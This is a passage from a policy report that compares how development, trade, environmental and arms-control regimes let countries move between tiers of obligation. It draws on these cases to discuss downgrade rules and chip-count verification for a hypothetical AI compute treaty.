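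The World Bank proposed to assess creditworthiness first. A country would have to show that it had lost all or most of its ability to borrow from the IBRD and could not meet its needs on the markets. The Bank would judge this on eight components, including political risk and company debt.

World Bank staff would then compare the country's income with the average for gap and blend countries, leaving out small states. That average was $2,226 in fiscal 2024. They would also look at the country's income when it graduated and where its income was heading. Finally, they would consider poverty, exposure to shocks, the quality of public institutions and the government's commitment to reform, which it might show by joining an IMF programme. Falling below the income line or losing creditworthiness would start a full review but would not guarantee a return.

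If a shock looked short, the Bank would offer one-off help for a fixed period and leave the country's status unchanged. It had already done this for six countries in 20 years. Jordan and Lebanon, for example, received help in 2019 to cope with the arrival of Syrian refugees, and Moldova and Mongolia received it during the pandemic. Temporary help also gives the Bank time to see whether a crisis will pass. An AI treaty could similarly suspend a few burdensome duties for a year while inspectors watched whether the state rebuilt its computing power.

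The average has the advantage of rising with the incomes of the countries it covers. But Sri Lanka, whose case prompted the proposal, would have been about 1.7 times above it, so its return would still have depended on the Bank's discretion. The average also depends on which countries are in the group. If well-off countries delay graduation, they raise the average and make it easier for others to return.

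IDA reports that donors and borrowers discussed the paper in Zanzibar in December 2023. It is unclear whether they adopted the framework or whether any country has since returned under it.

Since 2019, a written rule has let a small island that borrows only from the IBRD enter or re-enter IDA if it meets four conditions. Its income must be at or below the level at which the Bank starts to discuss graduation from the IBRD ($7,805 in fiscal 2024), it must be highly vulnerable to natural disasters or climate change, it must have limited access to commercial credit, and it must be unable to borrow enough from the IBRD on terms it can afford. Fiji, which had never been in IDA, entered this way in July 2019. Governments can check most of these conditions in advance, so the island rule is much more predictable than the 2023 framework.

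### The UN's list of least developed countries

The United Nations keeps a separate list of least developed countries (LDCs), which had 45 members in April 2024. These countries get benefits such as duty-free access to many export markets. The UN Committee for Development Policy, a group of 24 independent experts, reviews the list every three years. It judges countries by income per person, an index of health and education, and an index of vulnerability to economic and environmental shocks.

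The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Handbook on the Least Developed Country Category* (2024) explains that leaving the list is deliberately harder than joining it. To join, a country must meet all three criteria at one review, and its new status takes effect within the year. To leave, it normally has to pass two of the three, at stricter thresholds and at two reviews in a row, and then gets at least three years to prepare. A country with more than three times the usual graduation income can leave on income alone. The gap between the thresholds for joining and leaving stops countries from moving on and off the list because of short-term changes. A similar gap in an AI treaty would stop a state whose stock of chips hovered around the threshold from repeatedly switching between heavier and lighter duties.

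The gap also makes it hard for a graduate to return to the list, because it could be too poor to graduate today but not poor enough to be included again. The handbook's inclusion procedure covers all countries in developing regions that are not on the list, so a graduate that became poor again could apply only on the same terms as a newcomer, by meeting all three criteria at the lower inclusion thresholds.

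Governments can refuse to join the UN's list, although they cannot veto their own graduation from it. Ghana refused in 1994, Papua New Guinea in 2006 and 2009, and Zimbabwe five times between 2006 and 2018. The committee has also turned countries away because it thought their troubles would pass, including Cameroon in 1997 and the Republic of Congo in 2000 and 2006. All of these countries except Ghana appear in the table of returns to IDA. Papua New Guinea and Zimbabwe accepted a return to IDA but refused to join the UN's list. Cameroon and the Republic of Congo were still in IDA in 2024. The committee could still have been right by its own criteria, since it considers structural obstacles to development, while IDA considers mainly income and creditworthiness.

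No graduate had rejoined the list by April 2024, and the next review is due in 2027. This is weak evidence that graduation lasts, because only eight countries have graduated, half of them since 2017. If each had the same 28% chance of falling back as IDA's graduates, there would be about a 7% chance that none had returned. Rejoining the list is also harder than returning to IDA.

The UN General Assembly wants graduation to be sustainable and "irreversible", and not to disrupt a country's development plans, according to Ajker Patrika's Bengali report on a resolution of October 2026. Irreversibility is a goal for how countries prepare rather than a one-way rule, since the procedure for inclusion still allows a return. A country that graduates too early loses its trade benefits while its economy is still fragile, so the UN tries to prevent relapses. In a September 2025 speech to ministers from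 the least developed countries, published as the United Nations' *Deliver on Sevilla Commitment, Empower Least Developed States*, UN Deputy Secretary-General Amina Mohammed praised plans for a support facility "so that no country slides backwards".

In practice, development institutions mainly respond by delaying a country's graduation from the least developed country group. Bangladesh was supposed to graduate in 2024 but got two more years because of the pandemic. On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly gave it and Nepal three more, until November 2029, and no country objected, according to bdnews24.com's *Bangladesh’s LDC graduation deferred by 3 years* (2026). At the 2024 review, Bangladesh's income per person was $2,684, about twice the graduation threshold, and it passed the other two criteria. About 73% of its exports benefit from the group's trade preferences, according to Ajker Patrika's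 *Bangladesh secures three-year LDC graduation deferment*. The Assembly cited conflicts that had disrupted energy supplies and uncertainty over trade. It also took account of Bangladesh's political transition, which the current rules do not recognise as a ground for delay. In return, it told Bangladesh to carry out reforms and report on them regularly.

This fits the argument that states are more reluctant to enter a tier if it is hard to leave. But Bangladesh would have wanted to keep its tariff-free exports even if returning were easy, so the case can't show how much the difficulty of returning adds to that reluctance.

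The UN Committee for Development Policy's *Reviewing the framework for graduation from the least developed country category* (2025) suggests a fixed transition of nine years after graduation, during which the committee would keep monitoring the country. A graduate that stopped meeting the graduation criteria in that time could ask to be readmitted. The committee would have to find that the problem was more than temporary, the UN's Economic and Social Council would have to agree, and the General Assembly would make the final decision.

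The proposal would close the gap for recent graduates, who would no longer have to fall to the lower inclusion thresholds. After nine years, they would face the same terms as any newcomer. The committee suggested including the proposal in a new General Assembly resolution, separate from the Assembly's decision on Bangladesh and Nepal.

### The OECD's list of aid recipients

Donor governments also need to agree on which countries they can give aid to and have it count as official development assistance, the measure used to compare donors' generosity. A committee of donors at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps the list of eligible countries. According to the UN Committee for Development Policy, a country leaves the list after its income per person has been above the World Bank's high-income line, $13,845 on 2022 figures,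 for three years in a row.

In 2017, after hurricanes devastated several Caribbean islands, the donors had to consider how a country could return to the list of aid recipients. Some of the islands, including British territories, were too rich to be on the list, and Britain complained that relief for them would not count as aid. That October the donors agreed to create a process for reinstating countries whose income fell back below the high-income line.

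An income rule works poorly after disasters because income figures come out only after the year has ended, and a rich island can lose most of its houses and still have an average income above the line. A compute threshold has a similar weakness if inspectors count chips that have no working power supply.

### Three ways back compared

| | IDA | UN list of least developed countries | OECD list of aid recipients |
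|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger for return | Lost creditworthiness and low income, judged flexibly for Sri Lanka | All three inclusion criteria, for structural reasons | Income back below the high-income line |
| Waiting time | No fixed period; under eight months after default for Sri Lanka | Up to three years until the next review, then less than a year | At least until new income figures appear |
| Who decides | The World Bank, with the backing of IDA's members | Expert committee, Economic and Social Council and General Assembly, with the country's consent | The donor governments |
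| What returns | Cheap loans or grants, on conditions; cancelled repayment duties for Sri Lanka | The group's trade and aid benefits, at once | Aid to the country counts as official assistance again, but no donor has to give any |

The OECD's rule comes closest to automatic return, and a return under it commits donors to the least. IDA and the UN, whose lists bring real benefits, leave more to judgement. Parties to an AI treaty would probably insist on judgement too, because they would give up inspections and other safeguards when they let a state move down. The World Trade Organization, which lets poor members subsidise exports, relies much more on numbers in deciding whom to re-include.

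If State S loses 10% of its chips a year, a rule based on each year's count would move it to lighter duties after four years. With a review every three years, as for the UN's list, State S would still be above the line at the first review and would stay under heavy duties until the sixth year, two years longer. But this schedule would also keep most short dips from lowering a state's duties, including a deliberate dip that ended before the inspectors came to count.

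## How trade and environmental treaties treat countries that fall back

Trade and environmental treaties mostly assign duties, whereas the development schemes provide help. A country that returns to the lighter tier of such a treaty may do things that other members have promised not to do, as could a state downgraded under an AI treaty.

### Export subsidies and the $1,000 line

WTO members may not give companies subsidies on condition that they export. The agreement that forbids this took effect in 1995 and exempts the countries on the UN's list of least developed countries. It also allowed twenty poorer countries named in its Annex VII(b), among them India, Egypt, Indonesia and Nigeria, to keep their export subsidies until income reached $1,000 per person. Honduras later joined them. Other developing members had eight years to phase out their export subsidies.

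The agreement did not cover what would happen if a country crossed the line and then became poor again. In June 1999, India and eight other members, including Egypt and Indonesia, objected in a joint paper, the WTO's *Preparations for the 1999 Ministerial Conference* (1999), that the rules did not foresee a graduate "experiencing a sudden fall" in income. They asked for the exemption to return automatically in that case. The Asian financial crisis had just hit Indonesia and Thailand, two of the nine, which probably explains the timing. The nine also wanted to raise the line to the top of the World Bank's lower-middle-income group, which would have exempted many more countries.

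Ministers granted the first request at their Doha conference in November 2001 and kept the income threshold at $1,000. Paragraph 10.1 of their decision, the WTO's *Implementation-related Issues and Concerns* (2001), keeps a country on the list until its income has reached $1,000, in constant 1990 dollars, for three years in a row. Under paragraph 10.4, a country that has left the list "shall be re-included" when its income "falls back below" $1,000. This return is almost purely automatic, since no committee votes on it and the country has no other conditions to meet.

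A country must spend three years above the line to leave the list. Paragraph 10.4 gives no number of years for returning, so one year below the line is apparently enough. The WTO's *Updating GNP Per Capita for Members Listed in Annex VII(b)* (2013) shows the effect of the three-year requirement.

| Member | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | On the list afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | $1,023 | $1,041 | $1,066 | No |
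| Guyana | $1,003 | $1,013 | $928 | Yes |
| Indonesia | $944 | $1,097 | $1,125 | Yes |
| Sri Lanka | $989 | $1,039 | $1,153 | Yes |

Guyana kept its exemption because it was above the line for two years but fell short in the third. If one year above the line had been enough to end the exemption, Guyana would have lost it on its 2009 figure and regained it on its 2011 figure. Indonesia and Sri Lanka were both richer than Egypt in 2011 but stayed on the list because they had crossed the line a year later than Egypt.

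Ministers also kept a disagreement over statistics from blocking the rule. They gave the WTO's subsidies committee until 1 January 2003 to agree on a method for calculating 1990 dollars, and decided that a method its chairman had already proposed would apply if it did not. The committee did not agree, so the chairman's method has applied ever since. An AI treaty could likewise set a default method for the disputed conversion between different chips.

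The rule for returning is less well drafted. Paragraph 10.4 sets the threshold at $1,000 without specifying 1990 dollars. On its 2011 figures, Egypt would return after its income fell by about 6% if the threshold is in 1990 dollars, but only after a fall of 66%, from $2,930, if it is in current dollars. The current-dollar reading would also make returns rarer every year, because inflation raises incomes in current dollars even when people are no better off.

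No country seems to have used the provision for returning to the list. Five of the 21 countries had left it by July 2013, and twelve had left by 2017, counting India and the eleven others named in *Leveling the Playing Field* (Dhingra and Meyer, 2021). An American trade notice in the Federal Register (2020), based on WTO calculations from May 2019, showed the other nine still on the list and none of the twelve back on it. Part of the reason may be that the chairman's method updates each country's income by its real growth. A currency collapse like Sri Lanka's in 2022 sharply lowers a country's income in current dollars but may hardly change this figure.

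The right to return also covers only countries that were once on the named list. A least developed country that graduates from the UN's list loses its exemption even if its income per person is below $1,000, because it was never listed in Annex VII(b). The least developed members asked the WTO to close this gap, and members were still discussing the proposal in 2022, according to the WTO's *Goods Council addresses high number of trade concerns, notification issues, LDC graduation* (2022).

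The rule would work badly for compute if negotiators copied it unchanged. Incomes change slowly, so a treaty loses little by waiting three years to confirm that a country has become richer. During a three-year wait, however, State S could complete more than a hundred training runs of 10^26 FLOP before its heavy duties began. When its computing power shrank, the rule would release it at the first count below 100,000, in the fourth year. If negotiators instead required one count above the line to impose heavier duties and three counts below it to lift them, State S would take on heavier duties at once and return to lighter ones in the sixth year.

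The WTO's asymmetry suits its purpose because it most wants to avoid withdrawing help from a country that is still poor. For negotiators who fear dangerous AI, releasing a state from heavier duties too early is the worse mistake. The WTO's figures are also about two years old when it publishes them. Chip data need not be that old, since a register like the one in Scher and colleagues' draft has to be updated every 90 days.

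### India's graduation

India created a new export subsidy scheme in 2015, the last of the three years that ended its exemption. The scheme gave exporters credits worth up to 5% of the value of their goods, which they could use to pay customs duties. In 2018 the United States brought a case against this scheme and four older ones, which benefited exports of steel, medicines and other goods. Dhingra and Meyer found that India's exports to the United States grew after the 2015 expansion and that this provoked the politically influential American metals and pharmaceutical industries. The US government's statement *United States Wins WTO Challenge to Indian Export Subsidies* (USTR, 2019) put the prohibited subsidies at over $7 billion a year.

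India agreed that it had graduated. It argued that it should get the same eight years as other developing members, starting from its graduation in 2017, and could therefore keep its subsidies until 2025. The United States replied that, under the agreement, the eight years ran from 1 January 1995, when the WTO's founding treaty took effect, and had therefore ended for everybody on 1 January 2003.

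India's best argument was about fairness. Egypt and Sri Lanka, which supported India, noted that developing countries already above $1,000 in 1995 had eight years to adjust, while the poorer countries on the list would get none if they graduated after 2003. Brazil, Canada, the European Union, Japan and Thailand sided with the United States.

The WTO panel ruled against India in October 2019. It held that Annex VII(b) only refers a graduating country to the eight-year rule as it stands, including its end date. It noted that India and four other members had formally proposed in 2011 that the eight years begin at graduation, and that the WTO's members had never adopted the proposal. On fairness, the panel said that listed countries had been exempt for as long as they stayed poor, and that graduation could not surprise them because it required three years above the income threshold.

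India had 90 to 180 days to withdraw the subsidies, depending on the scheme, according to the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan's *Panel report in India Export Related Measures*. India appealed in November 2019 instead. The WTO's appeal body stopped working the following month because the United States had blocked new appointments, so nobody could hear the appeal and the ruling never became binding. Under India's interpretation, its exemption would have ended in 2025 anyway.

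The drafters had tied the transition to a calendar date, even though countries would graduate at different times. The same mistake in an AI treaty could give early graduates years to build an inspectorate and late ones no time.

India also shows the problem with using an indicator that doesn't measure the harm. Export subsidies hurt competitors abroad, and the damage depends on how much a country exports. The exemption depends on income per person, so India still qualified when it was one of the world's largest economies. The agreement partly corrects for this by ending a poor country's exemption for an individual product once the country becomes competitive in it on the world market. Chips per person would be a similarly poor criterion for an AI treaty, since a populous state could hold a very large number of chips and still be in the lightest tier.

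### Ratchet clauses

Some trade agreements deliberately include a one-way rule. The Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP), which took effect in 2018 and covers countries around the Pacific as well as Britain, opens members' service markets to companies from other members. Each government lists the existing laws it wants to keep even though they break the agreement's rules. It may later amend a listed law, but only if the amended law conforms to the rules at least as well as it did "immediately before the amendment".

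Suppose a government has listed a law that limits foreign ownership of shipping companies to 49%, and later raises the limit to 60%. It can never go back to 49%, or even to 59%. Under a weaker rule, called a standstill, the government could return to the listed 49% but go no lower.

The purpose of barring a government from undoing a reform is to make the reform credible to investors. Once a foreign company has bought 60% of a shipping firm, it cannot easily recover its money, and the government may be tempted to change the law back. Investors who expect this will stay away or ask for a higher return. The government therefore gains from being unable to change its mind, as Soviet planners would have.

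Making reforms permanent may discourage governments from experimenting. A minister who would try a 60% limit for two years may refuse if the change is permanent, just as a state may stay at 99,000 chips to avoid a permanent tier. Vietnam's terms suggest that governments take this risk seriously. For three years after the agreement took effect for it, Vietnam could undo reforms as long as its laws did not become more restrictive than they were on the first day. In exchange, it had to give the other members 90 days' notice and could not withdraw benefits that a foreign company had already acted on.

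The clause also has permanent exceptions. Governments can list whole sectors in which they remain free to adopt stricter rules, and they can invoke national security. In a balance-of-payments crisis, when a country is running out of foreign currency, they can restrict payments abroad, normally for no more than 18 months and only if they relax the restrictions as the crisis eases. So even an agreement built around a one-way rule gives a country in economic collapse some temporary relief, though that relief is from the agreement's rules on payments.

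A ratchet clause is a weak precedent for a permanent AI tier. A government triggers the clause only by choosing to liberalise, and it can leave out sectors where it expects to regret liberalising, whereas a state in a compute tier may lose its chips because a foreign supplier cut it off. The clause also locks in one law at a time, while a permanent tier would lock in every duty that comes with it.

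The reliance argument applies better to an AI treaty. Other governments might scale back their own AI programmes or spying because inspectors are present in State S. They would then be relying on State S's duties as investors rely on a 60% limit, and a sudden switch to lighter duties would harm them. That is a good reason for notice and a transition period, such as Vietnam's 90 days, but a weaker reason for permanent duties.

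### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Article 5 lets a developing country delay its duties by ten years if it consumes less than 0.3 kg per person a year of the original controlled substances, weighted by how much damage they do to ozone. Rich countries stopped consuming CFCs, apart from a few exempted uses, by 1996 and Article 5 countries by 2010, so Article 5 postponed a country's duties without removing them.

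Consumption here means a year's production plus imports minus exports, so it can fall. Article 5 applied its 0.3 kg limit on the day the Protocol took effect for a country "or any time thereafter until 1 January 1999". A developing country that started above the limit could therefore join the group with lighter duties by consuming less, but only until that date. This combines automatic return with an expiry date, which neither the WTO nor the development institutions use.

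The parties also decided cases one by one. In 1997 they accepted South Africa, which had been on the full schedule, as a developing country. In exchange, South Africa promised not to ask the Protocol's fund, which pays for poorer countries' costs, for help with commitments it had already made as a developed country. This comes close to a conditional downgrade, because South Africa got the slower schedule for later substances but had to pay for its earlier commitments itself.

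The closest cases to a state whose computing power has collapsed are former Soviet republics. The parties did not at first list them as developing countries, and their economies shrank severely in the 1990s. The parties moved several of them to the group with lighter duties, including Georgia in 1996, Armenia in 2002 and Turkmenistan in 2004. The last two moves came after the 1999 date, so the parties were evidently willing to make exceptions to it for countries that they had classified wrongly or that had become much poorer.

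Some countries have moved to heavier duties at their own request. Slovenia in 2000 and Romania in 2007 asked the parties to remove them from the developing group. They gave up little, because both were joining or had just joined the European Union, which had stricter rules on these chemicals. A state might volunteer for the heavy tier of an AI treaty if it already met those duties for another reason, such as an alliance that required inspections.

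The Montreal Protocol controls the production and consumption of new chemicals, but not the CFCs already in old refrigerators and insulating foam, which can leak and do damage for decades after a country has stopped buying any. Similarly, a state whose chips have failed may still have the model weights it produced earlier, and a count of its remaining chips does not include those weights.

### Lowering a climate pledge

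Under the 2015 Paris Agreement, each country sets its own climate target and submits a new one every five years. Article 4.3 says each new target "will represent a progression" beyond the previous one and should reflect the country's highest possible ambition, given its circumstances. Article 4.11 allows a country to adjust its current target at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition". Diplomats often call this arrangement a ratchet.

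In 2017 the Trump administration debated whether the United States could stay in the Paris Agreement while weakening its target of cutting emissions to 26–28% below the 2005 level by 2025. The White House counsel, Donald McGahn, reportedly believed that Article 4.11 ruled this out. The article allows a country to make its target more ambitious, and a natural reading is that it does not allow the reverse.

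Susan Biniaz, the State Department's main climate lawyer during the negotiations, disagreed, as did others who had worked on the text. They argued that Article 4.11 encourages higher targets without forbidding lower ones. Countries must have a target and report on it but are not obliged to reach it, so it would be odd if they could legally miss a target but not lower it. Article 4.3 also uses "will" where binding articles use "shall", and it concerns the next target rather than the current one.

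Biniaz's reading seems legally stronger, though no court has ruled on it. It made little political difference, because Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. He had promised to do so during his campaign, so the episode is weak evidence that a ratchet drives countries to leave. But it shows that an ambiguous rule on whether countries may reduce their duties can help those who want to leave, since they can present withdrawal as the only lawful way to get lighter duties.

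Countries can also lower a target without appearing to. Brazil's December 2020 update to its Paris Agreement pledge kept the promise to cut emissions by 43% by 2030, but raised the estimate of emissions in 2005, its baseline year, so the same percentage allowed more emissions. Brazil restored its earlier level of ambition in 2023. A state could do something similar under an AI treaty if it were allowed to revise how it converts its chips into H100-equivalents, because its reported stock could fall below 100,000 even if it had lost no chips.

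### Does the reason for the duty go away?

Whether any of these rules is a good model for an AI treaty depends on why its duty exists and whether that reason disappears when the indicator falls.

| Rule | Indicator | Reason for heavier treatment | Does a fall in the indicator remove the reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDA's faster repayments | Income and creditworthiness | Richer countries can repay sooner | Yes |
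| Loss of trade benefits after leaving the UN's list | Income, health and education, vulnerability | The country no longer needs help | Largely, if the fall lasts |
| WTO ban on export subsidies | Income per person | The country can afford to follow the common rule | Yes, though its subsidies still hurt competitors |
| CPTPP ratchet clause | None | Investors have relied on the reform | Not applicable |
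| Montreal Protocol's faster schedule | Consumption per person | The country adds more to the damage and can afford to stop | Yes for new chemicals, but not for old stock |
| Progression under Paris | None, since countries set their own targets | The world as a whole must emit less | Not applicable |

The rules that let countries return most freely to lighter duties rely on income. Income is close to being the reason some countries have heavier duties, because the treaties require more of countries that can bear more. The Montreal Protocol's indicator instead measures part of the harm, and that treaty covers only new harm.

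An AI treaty would tier states by compute mainly because compute indicates how much harm they could do to others. The Montreal Protocol is therefore a better model than the income-based schemes. But the Protocol does not account for old stock, and this omission matters even more for AI because State S would still have its model weights after its chips were gone.

Income-based rules do carry over to the question of who pays. A state whose economy has collapsed may be unable to fund a permanent inspectorate, even though other governments still have good reason to want one there. The other parties could then pay for it and leave the duty in place, much as the Montreal Protocol's fund pays poorer countries to phase out chemicals.

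The answer also differs between duties within the same tier. Automatic return suits chip registers and inspections fairly well, but the duty to guard weights should last as long as the weights are worth stealing. Limits on training runs are an intermediate case. When State S drops below the threshold, it has lost only a third of its chips, so the reason for limiting its training is almost as strong as before. If it had only a few hundred chips left, a 10^26 FLOP run would take it more than a decade, and the limit would matter much less unless its training methods had greatly improved.

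## Whether a state can prove that a capability is gone

A country that wants to return to the World Bank's cheap loans has to show that it has become poorer, but a state that wants to leave the heavier tier of an AI treaty would have to show that it has lost a capability. The other parties would worry about anything missing from its declaration. Nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors have dealt with this problem for decades, and their rules are the closest precedent for a downgrade, although AI models, unlike uranium, can be copied.

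### When nuclear and chemical inspections end

States without nuclear weapons that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept safeguards, which means they account for their nuclear material and let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the accounts. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) is the template for these agreements. Under it, safeguards on material end once the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for nuclear purposes, or has become practically irrecoverable. They also end in the exporting country when material goes abroad and the receiving state takes responsibility for it. If recovering uranium from waste is impractical only for now, the state has to consult the agency about which safeguards should apply.

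A state's safeguards agreement with the IAEA lasts as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if the state has used up all its uranium and has nothing left to count.

These rules carry over to chips fairly easily. State S could take a chip off its register once inspectors had watched it being shredded or, if the chip was exported, once the buyer's government had registered it. State S would have to admit inspectors even if its register were empty.

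The IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997) widened inspectors' rights after the discovery that Iraq had run a secret nuclear programme alongside its declared one. It distinguishes a closed-down facility from a decommissioned one. A closed-down facility has stopped operating and no longer holds nuclear material, but still has its equipment. Inspectors can go anywhere on the site, normally at 24 hours' notice. A facility counts as decommissioned only when its operator has removed the essential equipment or made it unusable, so that nobody can handle nuclear material there any more. Inspectors may still visit to confirm this.

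By analogy, a data centre is closed down when its chips are switched off, and may be decommissioned once they are gone. Which equipment counts as essential would depend on why the state's compute shrank. Nobody will sell State S any chips, so an empty hall is of little use to it even if the power and cooling still work. After a market collapse, a company could legally import cheap chips and refill the hall, so inspectors would have a reason to keep visiting until the owner had also removed the power and cooling equipment.

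The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, requires its members to destroy the plants where they made chemical weapons. In exceptional cases a member may convert a plant to peaceful use, provided the converted plant is no easier to turn back into a weapons plant than any other civilian plant. Inspectors then have unimpeded access to it for ten years after the convention's organisation certifies the conversion. After that, the organisation's executive council decides what further checks to carry out.

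Under the convention's test for conversion, State S would qualify for lighter duties only when it could rebuild a frontier programme no faster than a country that had never had one. With 98,415 chips, its old model and most of its engineers, State S would fail the test.

### South Africa

South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then given them all up. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) gives the dates. By the end of 1989 the country had six complete bombs and the uranium core of a seventh. In February 1990 the president, F. W. de Klerk, ordered their destruction. Technicians melted down the weapons' highly enriched uranium and had returned all of it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation by 6 September 1991. South Africa had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that July, and its safeguards agreement took effect ten days after the last of the uranium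 was returned.

South Africa's first declaration to the IAEA listed the uranium but left out the bombs. Demetrius Perricos, a former inspector, recalls in an interview published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, that hundreds of kilograms of enriched uranium were by then stored in a safe as ingots. He also says that inspectors had learned from Iraq and North Korea to check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if everything on it is what and where the state says it is, and complete if nothing is missing, which is much harder to check.

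In September 1992, after ten months of inspections in South Africa, the IAEA's team reported no evidence that anything was missing. Olli Heinonen, a former IAEA official, notes in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program* that the report mentioned no sign of a weapons programme either. The team's one odd finding was that the uranium-235 in the records of two enrichment plants did not add up.

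Uranium-235 is the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. An enrichment plant divides natural uranium into a small part with more of it and a large part, the waste, with less. No uranium disappears on the way, so an inspector who knows how much went in can calculate how much bomb material came out:

P = F × (f − w) / (p − w)

Here F is the natural uranium fed in and P the product, both in kilograms, while f, p and w are the shares of uranium-235 in the feed, the product and the waste. Suppose a plant takes in 1,000 kg at 0.711% and makes a product of 90%. If the waste contains 0.30%, the plant has produced 4.6 kg. If the waste contains only 0.25%, it has produced 5.1 kg. A tiny error in the records of the waste therefore changes the estimate of the product by 12%. For a plant that had made 400 kg, 12% is almost 50 kg, and the IAEA's rule of thumb is that 25 kg of uranium-235 in this form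 is enough for a bomb. (These figures are invented, since South Africa did not publish its own.)

The team reviewed many thousands of operating records, including those from periods when the pilot plant was idle. It also studied technical reports on chemical losses peculiar to South Africa's process. By September 1993 it had judged that the discrepancy at the pilot plant, which had made the bomb material, was within normal uncertainty. The balance of the second plant, which made uranium for reactors, was still unresolved.

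By then de Klerk had told parliament about the bombs, on 24 March 1993. On 17 March he had ordered officials to destroy the programme's documents, and they finished the day before the speech. The inspectors could audit the uranium because the enrichment plant's records had survived, but they had much less evidence about the weapons. South Africa had kept no records of how it dismantled its first device or the experimental ones, and none of the programme's natural and depleted uranium, which it had regarded as ordinary metal.

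In its statement for 2010, 19 years after South Africa's first declaration, the IAEA for the first time included the country among those where it had found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity. Much of the delay was legal, because the IAEA draws this conclusion only for countries with an Additional Protocol, which South Africa adopted in 2002. But even after that, a cooperative government with a small programme waited eight years.

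Kelley (2023), in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*, draws lessons from South Africa, Iraq and Libya, where he took part in the inspections. The first is that nobody should destroy evidence before it has been thoroughly analysed. But drawings of a bomb help anyone who wants to build one, so the IAEA team asked South Africa to keep its remaining archive for three months in case of questions and then destroy it. Similarly, training logs and saved intermediate versions of a model would help State S prove what it had trained, but would also help it or a thief train the model again.

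The team also had to define destruction. It counted a part as destroyed if nobody could measure or reproduce its critical dimensions, if its function was no longer recognisable, or if rebuilding it would be no faster or cheaper than starting afresh. It applied a similar standard to two shafts that South Africa had dug in the Kalahari desert for nuclear tests. Workers filled the shafts with sand and concrete plugs, and the team considered them useless once repairing them would cost more than digging new ones.

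By this test, a capability is gone when having had it gives a state no head start. State S's weights would pass once free models had overtaken them, even if the state kept the file.

### Iraq

South Africa invited the inspectors in, but Iraq had to accept them after losing the 1991 war. The UN Security Council's Resolution 687 required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, and told the IAEA to plan for monitoring that would continue after the nuclear programme was removed. The Council approved the plans that October. Kelley describes a quasi-military operation against a highly uncooperative government. The IAEA took tonnes of nuclear material out of the country, and by his account the old nuclear programme was completely destroyed in the early 1990s.

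In 1997 the IAEA told the Security Council that it saw no sign that Iraq could still physically produce useful amounts of bomb material, but that the country still had its experienced scientists and engineers. Inspectors therefore kept watching the sites, machine tools and imports that these people would need to restart the weapons programme. This monitoring stopped when the inspectors left in December 1998, and they did not return until November 2002.

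In early 2003 Iraq reversed course and cooperated extensively. By then the IAEA had a large standing team with years of experience in the country, and according to Kelley it thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme of any kind. An American-led coalition invaded that March anyway. The Security Council did not formally end the inspectors' mandate until 2007, when there had been nothing to find for well over a decade.

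One of Kelley's lessons is that other governments may refuse to believe that a state has disarmed, even when it has. In Iraq the evidence was good, but the governments that mattered most rejected it. The parties to an AI treaty could also reject good evidence from State S if a downgrade depended on their vote. The Iraq case is also encouraging for State S, because the inspectors reached the right answer about a hostile state with plenty of expertise. They checked whether Iraq had the means to use its knowledge and never had to show that the knowledge was gone.

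### Chips that have left the register

Chips are more like uranium than like knowledge because they are physical, expensive and hard to make, and an inspector can count them. But how much a count proves depends on whether the chips were registered in the first place.

For registered chips, random sampling works very well. Suppose State S reports after four years that 98,415 of its 150,000 chips still work and 51,585 have failed, and that it has kept the failed ones. If it were really still at the 100,000 line, at least 1,585 of the "failed" chips, or 3.1% of the pile, would have to work. The chance that inspectors who test n randomly chosen chips find at least one working chip is

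1 − (1 − 0.031)^n

This is about 96% for 100 chips and 99% for 150. Two inspectors could probably do the tests in a few days. Shredding the pile afterwards would prevent anyone from repairing the chips.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates twenty ways of checking compute by how ready they are. Physical inspection, trade data analysis and rough monitoring of electricity use work today, though no published study reports how often electricity data would raise a false alarm. Chip registers and software checks of a chip's location need engineering but no new research. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that replies within a thousandth of a second is at most 150 km away. The paper cites an estimate that such a system would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million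 over several years.

Location checks could confirm that chips State S had sold were now in the buyer's country. They could not confirm State S's claim that other chips had failed, because neither a broken chip nor a working one locked in a cupboard would respond.

The tools for showing what chips are doing are the least ready. Meters built into chips to count FLOP, and cryptographic proofs of how a developer trained a model, still need research. Built-in controls of this kind would take between 18 months and four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough. The lack of these tools is a serious problem for a treaty that limits training, but it matters less for a downgrade based on the number of chips, because inspectors can count a chip without knowing what it has calculated.

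Unregistered chips are the main obstacle to proving that a capability is gone. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping known chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under control, and finding hidden ones. As dangerous training comes to need less compute, they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million would still be unaccounted for after a more thorough search.

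Large data centres can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs a cooling plant that looks out of place on a building of only about 2,000 square metres. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or a supermarket. With 100 chips, everything fits into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One researcher's program for recognising data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that this is a single open-source analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better. But if a government actively hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can fully rule out even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

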